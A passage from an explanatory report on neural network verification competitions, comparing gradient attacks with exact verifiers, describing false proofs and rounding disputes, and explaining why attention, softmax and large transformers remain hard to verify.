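On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 973 counterexamples, so the more elaborate search added only 2%. Both tools found 33 on CIFAR-100 and 662 on safeNLP. The count leaves out any counterexamples that every tool missed. Still, for a tester who only wants misclassified inputs, a good gradient attack seems to find nearly all those that today's exact search can find, so exact search is mainly useful for showing when there are none left to find.

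The two artificial benchmarks show where a plain attack fails. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them in 2026, and SuperSimple found none. SAT ReLU encodes logic formulas of up to 100 variables as networks, much like the NP-completeness proof does. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 instances, while SuperSimple found 34 of the 50 solutions and gave 14 wrong answers. Trained networks could also contain well-hidden counterexamples, but these results do not show how common they are.

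### False proofs and rounding

Verifiers can have bugs. Every SoundnessBench instance in 2025 had a counterexample, yet NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of the 50 instances and CORA for 18. In the same year, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's results conflicted with a counterexample. These conflicts may come from NNV's statistical method for larger networks, which offers only probabilistic guarantees.

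NeuralSAT fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, when it gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on SoundnessBench.

Rounding makes some of these disputes hard to resolve. In 2025, the organisers found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently. With a tolerance of one millionth, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV lost points for all the false proofs just described, but with no tolerance, they lost points for none of them. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region and replayed it with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample that missed breaking the property by no more than 0.0001 earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

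A tester should therefore replay counterexamples on the hardware the finished system will use. The organisers' long-term goal is to require verifiers to write out their claimed proofs so that another program can check them.

### Attention, softmax and smooth functions

Language models are transformers, and much of a transformer is not piecewise linear. An attention layer combines information from different tokens (in an image, a token is a small patch). It computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers from one by numbers from the other. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Finally, the layer multiplies these weights by other numbers computed from the tokens.

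A plain feedforward network multiplies only by fixed weights, but in attention both factors can change with the input, as *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) points out. A MILP allows only linear constraints, so it cannot exactly represent a product of two variables, the exponentials in softmax, or smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

A verifier can still put linear bounds around these functions, but splitting works less well than it does for a ReLU, where one split makes the bounds exact. Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1. At x = y = 0.5 the true product is 0.25, but the tightest linear bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Halving both ranges produces four cases, each with a gap of 0.125 at its centre. Each further halving divides the gap by four but never closes it. A search on a smooth network can therefore prove a property that holds with some margin,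 but it may never settle one that only just holds.

α,β-CROWN can split the ranges of general nonlinear functions using a method called GenBaB, which is often good enough in practice. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses networks that predict how to run a power grid, and involves sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of its 69 instances.

### Transformers in 2026

The competition's main transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers for CIFAR-10. One has two layers and divides each image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. A language model, by comparison, may read thousands of tokens. The designers replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one to make verification easier. The classifiers are right on about 60% of unaltered images, and the properties to be verified allow each pixel to change by at most one brightness level out of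 255.

α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026, so it made no visible progress on this benchmark. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 in 2026. That result needs confirmation, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The designers had also removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. A program that answered "proved" every time would get full marks.

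These transformers have at most 76,000 weights. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, has more than 10,000 times as many. Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The vision transformers are harder to verify than VGG16 despite being much smaller, so size is not the only obstacle.

safeNLP does involve language, but it avoids verifying the language model. A model first turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the benchmark draws a box around each group. The verifier then checks only the small classifier that reads these numbers, for instance to detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. It is a test input for the small classifier, but not necessarily for the whole system.

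Several papers try to tighten the bounds for transformers. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises the softmax function exactly, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses ReLUs to refine the approximation. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) focuses on the attention layer.

So far, exact-style methods have been applied to real language models only one layer at a time. To understand these models, researchers often train a simpler network to stand in for part of a layer, because the simpler network's neurons are easier to interpret. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to bound how far the stand-in can differ from the original when someone rephrases the input.

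For one type of stand-in at layer 1, they proved that typically no value differs by more than 1, which is about as much as rephrasing changes the model's own values. The proven bounds were larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so looseness in the bounds was not the only cause. Training the stand-in with verification in mind cut the proven bound at layer 6 by about 90%.

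These guarantees do not extend from the prompt to the model's answer. Verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so Ladner and Althoff built a region for each layer around the internal values that actual paraphrases produced, instead of passing one region through the whole network.
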